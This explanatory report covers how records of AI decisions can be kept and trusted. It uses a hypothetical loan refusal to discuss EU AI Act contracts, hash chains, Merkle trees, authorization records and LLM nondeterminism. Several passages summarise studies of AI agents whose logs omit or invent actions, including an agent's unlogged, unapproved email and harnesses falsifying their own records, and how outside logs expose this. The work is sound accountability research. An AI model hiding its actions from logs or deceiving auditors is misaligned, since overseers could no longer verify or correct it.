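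The agreement has to give the vendor what it needs to comply with the Act. If the Act requires little detail about individual loan decisions, the agreement requires little too. Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't need such an agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The vendor might use one of these tools to convert bank statements from PDF to plain text. If the tool dropped the minus signs, an overdraft of $400 would become savings of $400, and the vendor would have no agreement under which to demand help.

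Article 25 lists more specific duties for a supplier when a customer adapts its system to a high-risk use. If the bank bought a general document-reading assistant and adapted it to judge credit applications, the bank could become the provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would then have to cooperate with the bank and give it adequate technical documentation, information about "known limitations and failure modes", and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

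This wording would be a good starting point for an audit clause in any AI contract. But the supplier can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms of sale might be enough. The bank would then be responsible for the system, and Article 25 would not require the supplier to help the bank examine it.

Neither provision expressly gives the bank access to the log of a single decision, so the bank would have to negotiate that access itself. The table shows what some common types of clause could achieve in the loan case and where each would fall short.

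| Clause | What it could secure | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Log access | The vendor hands over every entry about one application within ten days of a request | The vendor can supply only what it recorded and still has |
| Longer retention | The vendor keeps its entries for as long as applicants can complain | The model company may delete its own records sooner |
| Notice of version changes | The bank can test a new language model before it reads any statements | Notice does not keep the old version running, and the bank may miss a change that nobody announces |
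| Audit right | The bank's auditor can inspect the vendor's systems and question its staff | The auditor relies on records that the vendor controls, unless someone else keeps a copy |
| Trade-secret clause | The vendor can disclose more, because the bank promises confidentiality | The bank may be unable to show the material to the applicant or her expert |

These clauses bind only the companies in the chain that have agreed to them. Suppose the vendor promises the bank two years of complete logs, but the model company keeps its records for only 30 days. If the bank needs a deleted record in month eight, it may be able to sue the vendor for money, but that would not recover the record. To prevent this, the vendor has to get the same promise from the model company before making its own. A large bank may have enough bargaining power to insist on that, while a small lender may have to accept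 standard terms.

The applicant is not a party to any of these contracts. The bank may have strong audit rights but decide not to use them over a single $15,000 loan. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, but someone must have the information needed to explain them.

Under the revised Article 77, authorities that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can get information through the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI products. If the market surveillance authority doesn't have the information, it must request it from the provider or deployer. A national equality body could use this power to investigate whether the lending software treats women worse than men. This would be more useful than one customer's request because the equality body could examine many decisions, but it too would be too late if the firms had already deleted the logs.

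Public buyers have the most leverage before they sign. A city buying software to allocate housing can make log access a condition of the contract and turn down suppliers that refuse. The AI Act will also bar public authorities from using certain high-risk systems that are missing from the EU's database, but registration doesn't show that a system's logs are any good. Until August 2030, an agency with an older, unchanged system may have to rely on its contract or on national law for any right to logs. US defence purchasing, discussed earlier, covers traceability only partially, which suggests that even experienced buyers leave gaps.

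### The party that must explain may lack the evidence

Lawyers can assign responsibility for a decision more easily than engineers can reconstruct how the decision was made. Jankov and Piernot (2026), in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argue that EU law is getting better at identifying which organisation bears the legal duty, but that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs. They attribute this to supply chains like the one in the loan case.

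When a company connects its software to an AI service, it often logs the inputs and outputs but not the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. This is the judgement of two practitioners rather than a count of how many companies have the problem.

In the loan case, the bank's log might contain the woman's statements and the label "irregular". A reviewer could read the statements, see a regular salary and correct the label without knowing anything about the language model. For her complaint alone, a record of inputs and outputs might be enough.

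The missing details matter when the bank tries to find the cause. The vendor may have changed its instructions so that one low month counted as irregular. The model company may have released a new version that handles tables badly. Or the bank's own software may have cut off the last four pages of the file. Each explanation puts a different firm at fault and suggests a different group of other applicants whose files need to be rechecked. If nobody can tell which explanation is right, the three firms can blame one another while the bank corrects only the cases that somebody complained about.

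Lawmakers can close the gap either by placing the duty to explain on whoever holds the evidence or by requiring the holder to share it with whoever must explain. The written agreements under Article 25 take the second approach, but they only get information from the model company to the vendor. The bank, which deals with the customer, needs its own contract with the vendor to obtain that information.

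The first approach also has a drawback, because it would answer only a small part of the woman's question. If the law sent her to the model company, the company could explain which version ran, but it would not know why the bank chose 0.80 as its threshold or what the vendor's scoring model did with the label.

### What happens inside organisations that keep records

Company policy already produces a lot of record-keeping. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems at work, and 87% reported that their organisation automatically records information about its system. Participants could give several reasons for keeping records. 74% chose monitoring or improving the system's performance, 65% chose checking that it works correctly or finding faults, and only 31% chose legal and regulatory compliance. The results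 suggest that many organisations would keep some records without a law such as Article 12.

Participants described keeping customer information, usage logs, performance measures and financial details, but the survey did not test whether these records were enough to reconstruct an output or trace a decision. Only 9% reported recording information about people affected by the system's results who were neither users nor employees of other organisations. High rates of logging are therefore compatible with the gap that Jankov and Piernot describe.

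Most participants seemed satisfied with what their organisation recorded, and only 15% agreed that it was failing to record something it should or would prefer to. But they were judging the records from inside the organisation, where the most common use was to monitor performance. An applicant disputing a decision might judge them differently. Outsiders also rarely tested the records, since only 11% of participants reported queries or challenges from other organisations. Even so, 16% reported problems such as missing details, irrelevant information or inconsistencies between systems.

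Chappidi and colleagues focus mainly on how record-keeping changes the people who do it. They build on Philip Agre's idea of "capture", which describes how organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. In one of their examples, employers log how often staff scan their badges at the office. Some employees scan in and leave soon afterwards, and Amazon reportedly responded by requiring visits of at least two hours. The records stay accurate, but a badge scan becomes a worse measure of whether someone spent the day at work.

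In the survey, 58% agreed that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of these 58 people called the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful or had started to take documentation seriously. But 23 participants reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described people who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit.

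That account shows how an audit can fail even when the auditor does everything properly. If the company controls the records, the auditor may see a version that existed only for the inspection. A tamper-evident log could expose changes to the records, but not a record that was false from the start.

Records can also discourage the conduct they are supposed to document. Suppose the bank requires loan officers to write a justification when they overrule the software, but not when they accept its score. An officer with 40 files to finish by five o'clock has a reason to accept the score. Managers could make this worse by using the log to rank staff. In the survey, 47% reported that their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and one participant described an "Orwellian feeling". The bank could reduce the problem by requiring a short reason in both cases and keeping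 the log out of performance reviews.

The survey is too limited to show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited 400 working people with software experience through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They screened them for experience with algorithmic systems and stopped when 100 had completed the full survey. The participants came from 21 countries and many industries, but most had five years' experience or less. A junior developer may not know what the company's lawyers keep or what its contracts require. The researchers also relied on participants' descriptions of their own experience and organisations, and did not inspect any logs.

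In a random sample of 100 people, a figure of 23% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. People who sign up for paid online surveys are not a random sample of practitioners, so the true uncertainty is larger. The question about resistance also combined open objections with secret evasion, so some of the 23 may have been thinking only of complaints. Successful evasion elsewhere may have gone unnoticed.

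The survey also did not compare organisations that keep records because of a law with those that do so because of a contract or their own policy, so it cannot show which of these works best. It does give examples of a problem that all three share when they leave the people being checked in control of the records.

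## How can a system keep records that can be trusted later?

Software can make it easy to detect when people change or delete entries in a record of their own conduct, but detecting an event they never recorded requires a second record kept by someone else.

### What an audit trail has to contain

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events and decisions that others can review. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) illustrates what it should hold with a hypothetical bank that offers mortgage customers an assistant called BankGPT. The bank built the assistant by further training a provider's language model on old customer-service transcripts. A customer follows the assistant's advice, and the bank's underwriters later find the recommended mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income. Investigators need to know which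 version gave the advice, which instructions and settings it used, and who had approved its release. In many organisations, investigators would have to piece this together from configuration files, test records and emails.

The proposed trail collects these facts throughout the system's life. In the loan case, it might contain the following:

| Stage | What the trail records | Possible entry in the loan case |
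|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Exact version, source, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, person responsible | The vendor chooses gpt-5-2025-08-07 to read bank statements |
| Adapting it | Versions of the training data, instructions, retrieved documents, tools and safety rules | Version 12 of the instructions, which defines "irregular" income |
| Evaluating it | Results, test data and known limitations | The error rate on 2,000 statements, none from people paid ten months a year |
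| Releasing it | Who approved the release, for what purpose and on what conditions | The bank's risk manager approves it for loans up to $20,000 |
| Running it | Settings in use, later changes, monitoring, incidents and the response to them | The applicant complains in December |

Engineering tools already record much of the technical information. Ojewale and colleagues want the same log to include human decisions, recorded as approvals, waivers and attestations. An approval authorises a step, such as using a dataset. A waiver permits a temporary exception to a normal control. An attestation is a formal statement, for example that testing is complete. Each one records who made the decision, why, and which systems it covers.

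Suppose the vendor had not finished testing version 12 by 1 April, and a manager waived the testing requirement until 1 May. The woman's refusal on 14 April would fall within that period. A technical log would show that version 12 read her statements, but only the waiver would show that the vendor knew it was using instructions it had not finished testing.

### Capturing, storing and using the records

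Ojewale and colleagues describe a design with three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code called emitters send an entry whenever something relevant happens, such as the end of a training run or a change of settings, and managers enter their own decisions through a form. The storage layer adds each entry to the end of a log. The use layer lets auditors check the log for alterations, extract all entries about one model or period, and export them as evidence. The system can also log those exports, so that people can see who inspected what.

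All entries share a basic format, with identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The vendor and the bank could both use this format so that their logs are easy to match. A regulator or industry body could add requirements for its own sector, such as an approval entry before every completed release.

Companies that won't share their logs can still make them useful to one another. For example, a company that supplies a model to a bank could publish a signed reference to an entry in its private log, together with the model version and a hash of the relevant file. If a court later orders the company to disclose the entry, the bank can check that it is the one the company referred to at the time.

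Ojewale and colleagues also wrote a small open-source Python library. Developers add a few lines to a training script to log each run, and a component on the server records hashes of requests and responses. A command-line tool prompts managers to enter the reason for an approval and its scope. The library is a demonstration, so it does not encrypt the log or control access to it. Ojewale and colleagues describe the extra work as modest. They leave to future research how auditors use such a trail and whether it changes anyone's behaviour.

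Even a perfect trail shows only the order of events. If the vendor changed its instructions on 10 April and the share of "irregular" labels doubled on 11 April, the new instructions are an obvious possible cause, but the model company might also have updated its servers that night. Somebody would have to rerun some applications to find out which change caused the increase.

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

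The simplest way to make such a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry's own content plus the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = SHA-256(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. A log of the loan decision might look like this, with invented four-character hashes standing in for the real ones of 64 characters:

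| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bank submits the applicant's statements | 0000 | a41f |
| 2 | The language model, using version 12 of the instructions, returns "irregular" | a41f | 7c90 |
| 3 | The scoring model returns 0.76 | 7c90 | e25b |
| 4 | The software applies the 0.80 threshold and refuses the loan | e25b | 19d8 |
| 5 | The bank sends the refusal letter | 19d8 | b63a |

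In October the vendor discovers that version 12 was faulty. To hide this, an employee edits entry 2 so that it names version 11.

1. An auditor recomputes the hash of entry 2 and gets 3e07. The log still lists 7c90, so the edit is obvious.
2. The employee replaces 7c90 with 3e07 in entry 2. But entry 3 still gives 7c90 as the previous hash, so the two entries no longer fit together.
3. The employee corrects the previous hash in entry 3. This changes the content from which the software computed entry 3's own hash, so that hash is now wrong as well, and correcting it breaks the link to entry 4.
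4. The employee recomputes everything up to entry 5, whose hash changes from b63a to f512. The log is consistent again.

An auditor can now detect the edit only by knowing that the last hash used to be b63a. An ordinary computer can hash a million short entries in seconds, so the vendor can easily rewrite its log and recompute the chain, but a rewrite always changes the last hash.

*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening tool for AI agents, acknowledges that anyone with administrative control of the tool's log can rewrite it from a chosen point and recompute the later hashes. They can also delete entries from the end, because the first four entries of a valid five-entry chain are themselves a valid chain. To rule out such changes, an auditor needs the last hash and the number of entries from a source outside the log. Replaying the chain can confirm that nobody has altered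 or shortened the log, as Ojewale and colleagues write, but only if the auditor has that outside information.

Using a secret key to compute each log entry's hash offers partial protection. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this method by changing, deleting, reordering and forging entries in ten-entry logs, and its verification program detected all 500 attempts. In the most sophisticated attack, the researchers forged the first entry's hash and copied it into the second entry so that the link looked intact. The attack failed because nobody can compute a valid hash without the key. The method would stop a burglar or a clerk who can edit the file but doesn't have the key, though it wouldn't stop the vendor, which has the key.

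### Merkle trees and outside checkpoints

A rewritten log can be detected with a checkpoint, which records the last hash and the number of entries at a certain moment. If the vendor sends a checkpoint to a regulator every night and one reads "5 entries, b63a", the vendor can't later produce a five-entry log ending in f512 without contradicting it. The checkpoint offers no protection until the regulator has it, so the vendor could still change an entry unnoticed on the afternoon it was logged.

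The outside party should have no stake in the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's cloud logging service, CloudTrail, which issues hashes so that customers can check their logs. Customers have to trust Amazon for this to work, and they can't rely on that trust if the dispute is with Amazon. Likewise, a checkpoint held by the vendor's own security team would protect the vendor against a dishonest employee but would do little to protect a loan applicant against the vendor.

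To verify one entry near the beginning of a hash chain with a million entries, an auditor has to recompute every later hash, and may have to read a million people's loan records to do it. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs.

In a log with eight entries, for example, the software hashes each entry, then hashes those eight values in pairs to get four, hashes the four in pairs to get two, and hashes the last two together to get one value, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the vendor supplies three values: the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, hashes the result with each of these values in turn, and checks that the final value matches the root in the checkpoint.

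Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. *Agent Flight Recorder* credits Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, with establishing this kind of proof.

The method would also work for individual customers. The bank could print the root on every refusal letter and later give the woman her own entry with its 20 hashes. She could then check that the entry had been in the log when the bank wrote to her, without seeing anyone else's data. But a dishonest bank could keep two logs and print different roots on different letters. Customers would notice only if they compared their letters or if the bank had to publish the root where everyone could see it.

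### Why a signed log cannot show that nothing is missing

All of these methods protect the records a vendor has made, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that none of them can show that the vendor recorded everything.

Zhao and colleagues give the example of an AI agent (a system that acts through tools) that reads a folder of legal documents, summarises them and can send emails. The firm that runs it says that "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify a period, a rule or any records. Zhao and colleagues therefore require four things to be stated before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

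The firm then makes a narrower claim that every email with an attachment the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a grant that a person had approved in advance. A grant is a formal permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash. Three separate systems keep records. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and the mail gateway, through which every external email must pass, records deliveries.

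There are three possible verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one email broke the policy.
- **Supported:** the records establish that they cover every relevant email, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither is true, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao and colleagues constructed four emails to show how the verdicts work.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Gateway's log | Result |
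|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sent under a named grant | A person approved this recipient and file three seconds earlier | Delivered, with the same recipient and file | Complied |
| Second | Sent after a user clicked "confirm" in the chat window | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivered to a press address | Broke the policy |
| Third | Sent, with no grant named | Lost for that hour during a storage migration | Delivered | Undecidable |
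| Fourth | No entry | No matching grant | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

The second email alone contradicts the firm's claim about March. The surviving records contain no grant for the third email, but the lost records may have included one. The fourth email appears in the gateway's records but not in the agent's log, which lists only three emails despite having a valid signature and an intact hash chain. The agent may have sent the fourth email, or a person may have used the same account. A gateway record of which program connected could have settled the question.

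The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent emails A and B, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent C without a grant and left it out of its log. An auditor who reads only the agent's log sees the same entries, hashes and signatures in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a method that never gives a wrong verdict must answer "undecidable". An outside checkpoint doesn't help, because the agent would have submitted the same hash either way. The gateway's log distinguishes the two histories because it includes C if C was sent.

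A claim is much easier to contradict than to support, because one well-documented exception can contradict it, while support requires evidence that would have exposed any exception. The proof assumes that the independent writer is accurate and outside the audited party's control. It doesn't guarantee that two records are enough, since an email sent by another route would appear in neither.

In the loan case, the bank's website could give every application a consecutive number before passing it to the vendor. If the website issued 10,000 numbers in April and the vendor's log contains 9,940 decisions, the vendor has 60 applications to explain, though some customers may have withdrawn. The model company's record of requests could provide another comparison, if the company has kept it.

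### What happened when researchers falsified the records

Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party may leave actions out but never invents them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of falsehood in coding agents, where a program called a harness passes messages between the model and its tools and also writes the log. They gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own log, then made it leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and add a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs.

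The researchers caught all 28 with a second log, kept outside the harness at the two points that no harness can avoid. One part recorded everything that passed to and from the model, and the other recorded which programs ran and which files changed. A short program then compared the two logs. Anything found only in the outside log was an omission from the harness's log, and anything only in the harness's log was an invention or an alteration.

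The researchers knew what was false in these 28 runs, so the result might overstate how well the method works in practice. In a stricter test, they set the comparison rules before the records existed and used a model from another company. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

Careful reading was an unreliable way to detect altered records. The most reliable AI model tested identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones. Panels of three people did worse, identifying 37% and wrongly flagging 10%. The alterations were designed to be subtle, as a dishonest vendor's would be.

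Omissions can also happen without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. When the model sends several together, the harness rejects the reply and asks again, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of its 28 records had such gaps but looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

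An outside log can contain false information if the data was altered before reaching it. In 14 further runs, the researchers changed the result of a software test from "failed" to "passed" before the model or the log received it. The log of model traffic recorded the false result. The log of running programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had actually failed, because the operating system had reported that the test ended in an error. The same could happen to the loan applicant if a file converter dropped the minus signs from her statements. The model company's log would match the vendor's, and only a record of the original file would reveal the error.

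The experiments covered five harnesses and tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers ran the outside log. If a company ran both logs, it could falsify both. Dai and colleagues therefore also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 requests, and every one matched their log exactly.

### Recording who authorised an agent's action

The second email in the Zhao example had a confirmation but no grant. Anyone who controls the agent's chat window also controls the record of what the user clicked, so the click is weak evidence of approval.

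The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on how to identify AI agents in a draft called the AI Identity Management System (AIMS). According to IDPro's *Assembly Required*, the people behind the draft thought that new proposals for identifying agents kept reinventing existing technology. They treat agents as "workloads", like any other running program that needs an identity, and combine established standards. One of these is OAuth, which people use when they let an app see their calendar. With OAuth, a separate authorisation server issues the permission, so the agent doesn't create the evidence of its own authority.

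Zhao and colleagues report that, under the draft, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft also requires tamper-evident audit records. These must include the requested action but need not give details such as the recipient. A log could therefore meet the requirement by showing that someone authorised the agent to send an email, without showing whether the email went to the firm's lawyer or a newspaper. Each organisation must also write its own policy on what needs approval.

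In *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*, Munoz (2026) proposes an addition that would close part of this gap. Before the agent acts, the system signs a record that specifies the exact request somebody authorised. A second record contains the hash of the request that the agent actually sent. If someone approved an email to a lawyer but the agent sent it to a newspaper, the two records would not match. Both documents are drafts that can still change, and neither creates a legal duty.

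Even an exact record of an approval doesn't show what the approver understood. Someone who approves 40 requests without reading them still leaves a record of 40 valid grants. Zhao and colleagues point out that asking for approval of every action may encourage people to approve without reading. They think one approval for a limited batch, such as several documents going to the same lawyer, is still easy to check and may get more attention.

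### What delivery platforms record by default

Most companies build, release and run software on third-party delivery platforms, and tend to keep whatever records these platforms produce automatically. Azarang surveyed the documentation of 47 such platforms, 20 for ordinary software and 27 for hosting models or agents. The survey found none that records by default a hash covering the whole combination of model version, instructions, tools and settings that determines an AI system's behaviour.

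The usual substitute is a version number, which 16 of the 27 AI platforms assign by default and don't let anyone change. But a system can change while its version number stays the same. On Google's Vertex AI, a fixed version can contain the storage address of a file, and the file at that address may change. On Vercel, a team can switch the model that responds without creating a new version of the application. Azarang also cites a study of the largest public model registry, in which about 41% of changes to model weights appeared in neither the model's name nor its documentation.

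General software delivery platforms record approvals more often than AI platforms do. Of the 20 general platforms, 13 record by default who approved a release and when, compared with 8 of the 27 AI platforms. The documentation for 14 of the AI platforms described no approval record. Some platforms record who requested a release but not who approved it. One has a detailed record that is off by default, and a customer who turns it on after an incident can't recover records from before then.

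The survey covers only what companies document, so a platform may record more than its manual describes. Azarang also had every entry graded twice, the second time without access to the first results. In the first grading, four AI platforms were counted as recording a hash of the whole combination by default, which would have refuted the main finding. They were not counted that way in the second, and Azarang used the stricter reading for all four. Customers can add what is missing. The loan vendor, for example, could hash its own instructions and settings at every release, but it would have to know that its platform doesn't already do this. OpenAI has scheduled some of its own version records to end on 30 November 2026 and directs customers to keep them in their own code repositories, which makes the customer's responsibility more explicit.

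### Storage and personal data

Disk space is rarely the main problem. If each of the five entries in the loan log takes one kilobyte, a million applications need about five gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Keeping the applicants' statements as well, at two megabytes per applicant, would take two terabytes. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, the outside log needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it was used to check, and 2.78 times as much as they stored it. Finding the relevant entries is a bigger problem, because a busy system can generate millions of them. Ojewale and colleagues say auditors will need tools that summarise the log and pick out anomalies.

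Complete records are hard to reconcile with privacy. A bank statement can reveal a person's rent, medical appointments and donations to a church. Keeping an independent record may give another organisation a copy that it can leak or misuse. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging hashes, short redacted summaries and technical details in the main trail, with a pointer to a fuller log that fewer people can open. They also warn against using audit trails as a pretext for watching workers or customers.

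If the bank kept only a hash of the woman's statements, a reviewer could confirm that a file she supplies in December is identical to the one the software read in April. But if she no longer has that file, nobody can recover it from the hash. A hash also doesn't always hide the original data. The language model returns only "stable" or "irregular", so anyone who has the hash of its answer can hash both words and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random value to the answer before hashing it, and storing that value separately.

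The same method lets the bank delete personal data when the retention period ends. Removing an old entry would break the chain if the log contained the data itself. Because the log contains only a hash made with a random value, the bank can delete the data and the random value, and the chain still verifies. An auditor can then see that an application existed but not what was in it.

Zhao and colleagues advise that the second writer's independent record also be selective, containing only what the verdict requires. To check the firm's email policy, the gateway needs the sender, recipient, time and attachment's hash, but not the text of the message. This keeps the second record small but limits the questions anyone can answer from it later. Checking a policy against disclosing a client's name, for example, would require reading the emails.

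### How signatures age

A digital signature is good evidence only while nobody can forge it. RSA, one of the most common signature methods, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Anyone who finds them can sign as the key's owner and put any date on the document.

Older RSA keys are becoming less safe. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November the company's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit keys, and to factor the keys themselves, with less work than before. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, according to the same article.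 Forging one signature still takes four billion requests, according to *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026).

These attacks matter most for signatures from outside parties, because the vendor already has the key for its own signatures. If a timestamping service had signed the vendor's checkpoints with a 1024-bit RSA key, a vendor able to break that key could replace an old checkpoint with one that matched its rewritten log. The attacks on RSA don't affect the hash chain, because it uses SHA-256, which doesn't depend on factoring. A checkpoint printed in a newspaper would also remain good evidence, because the vendor can't change every copy.

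Other methods may be affected as well. On 2 December 2026 US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to methods that can withstand quantum computers. Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the agencies didn't say which systems the discoveries affected. A company with years of signed logs therefore can't tell from the announcement whether its logs are at risk. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to replace an algorithm is more important than picking one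 and trusting it.

Signatures may weaken over time, which is a minor concern for a dispute eight months after a loan refusal but matters more for a mortgage that the customer repays over 25 years. The bank can renew the signatures. Suppose one timestamping service signed a checkpoint in 2026, and another signs both the checkpoint and that signature in 2036 with a stronger method. A reviewer in 2046 can then be confident that the first signature existed by 2036, even if anyone could forge it by 2046. The renewal has to happen before forgery becomes practical, so someone at the bank must keep track of it for as long as the customer might dispute the mortgage.

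## Can an AI system be made to repeat its output?

Engineers can make a language model repeat its output exactly if the weights, hardware and software stay the same and the operator accepts slower service. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic don't guarantee this to customers who use their models over the internet. Even a repeatable model can't repeat a decision after its developer retires it or the documents used for that decision change.

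### Four meanings of repeating a decision

A bank that claims it can reproduce a refusal could mean four different things:

| What repeats | Meaning in the loan case | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| The same bits | Every number behind the label matches, down to the last binary digit | Whether correcting one input, and nothing else, changed the result |
| The same text | The language model writes the same words | Whether the answer in the log is one the model really gives |
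| The same verdict | The bank refuses again, even if the wording or score differs slightly | Whether the refusal holds up |
| The same distribution | Over many runs, "irregular" comes up as often as it would have in April | Whether the applicant was unlucky |

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar classification. Its standards, from strictest to loosest, are identical bits, a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning.

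If the software drew the label at random, the applicant most needs to know how likely each label was. Suppose the model gave "irregular" a probability of 27%, and the label "stable" would have raised her score to 0.83, enough for approval. A single rerun would settle little, because it would have about a three in four chance of approving her. A hundred reruns would produce "irregular" about 27 times, give or take nine, which would show that she was refused by bad luck. If the software ran at temperature zero, she mainly needs to know whether rerunning it gives the same verdict.

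The bank's engineers need more than that to find the cause. Suppose they restore four missing pages of her statements and the label changes to "stable". If the label sometimes changes on its own, they would have to run both versions many times before attributing the change to the pages. With exact repetition, one run of each version is enough. Exact repetition also helps outsiders who check a provider's output by recomputing it.

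### Why answers differ at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the software always picks the token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model scores highest. Identical scores would always give identical text, but in practice the scores shift slightly from run to run, so the text can change.

The shifts come from rounding. Computers store these scores as floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of significant digits. Suppose a computer kept three. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which the computer rounds back to 1,230, so the 4 disappears. The result of a longer sum, such as 1,230 + 4 + 4 + 4, then depends on the order of addition:

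- From left to right, each 4 disappears in turn and the total is 1,230.
- In pairs, (1,230 + 4) + (4 + 4) becomes 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

The exact answer is 1,242. Real models keep more digits than this, but they do billions of additions for each token.

The order of addition can depend on how busy the server is. Servers process requests from many users in batches, because graphics processors are most efficient when they have plenty of work in parallel. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers. When a request arrives alone, the software splits its sum between two parts of the processor so that neither is idle, and adds the numbers in pairs. When four requests arrive together, each part takes whole sums and adds the numbers in each from left to right. With the numbers above, the same request would give 1,240 on a quiet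 server and 1,230 on a busy one. The applicant's label could therefore depend on how many other people were using the model at that moment.

If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it normally gives exactly the same answers. But a single user doesn't control or see the other requests in the set, so the answers look random. Many engineers had instead blamed the unpredictable order in which the processor's cores finish their work. Horace He tested this explanation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) by running the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor, and he got identical bits every time.

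Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) found in *BlockLock* that one default software component on Nvidia's H100 processor gave varying results even when the server handled a single request. In one run, a token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5 at step 280, which put another token ahead and changed the rest of the text. Switching off the component made the repeated runs identical.

### How one changed token alters the rest

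A language model generates each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already produced, so one different token can change the text that follows. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), at temperature zero. The first 102 tokens were identical in every answer. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers diverged further after that, resulting in 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

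Both birthplaces are correct, so this difference in wording didn't change the meaning, but other differences can. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to choose a software function and fill in its inputs, much as an agent does when it acts. Changing only the other requests in the batch altered the function call in two of the 188. In their wider tests, ordinary batching produced the same text in only 53% of comparisons. The tests used different material, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the wording changes much more often than the action.

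The applicant's risk depends mainly on how close the model came to choosing the other label. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured how token probabilities vary between runs on four models. The variation was substantial for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 and 1. At temperature zero, a small shift won't overturn a lead of 73% to 27%, but it could easily overturn one of 50.1% to 49.9%.

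Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how much the output would vary. This could help in a dispute, because the vendor can record the token probabilities during the original run instead of trying to recreate them months later. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface, for example, can return up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. A reviewer who saw "irregular" logged at 50.1% would know that the label was close to a coin toss, even if the model no longer existed.

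Variation has little room to accumulate when a model outputs only a one-word label. But if the model first writes 800 words of reasoning about the applicant's income, a change in the third sentence could lead to a different label at the end. The label's probability could then be misleading, because the model may assign 99% probability to "irregular" after one chain of reasoning and 99% to "stable" after another.

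### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct fix is to add the numbers in the same order no matter how many requests are in the batch. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a graphics processor, are called batch-invariant if they follow this rule. In the worked example, a batch-invariant kernel might always add in pairs, even when the server is busy and adding from left to right would be faster.

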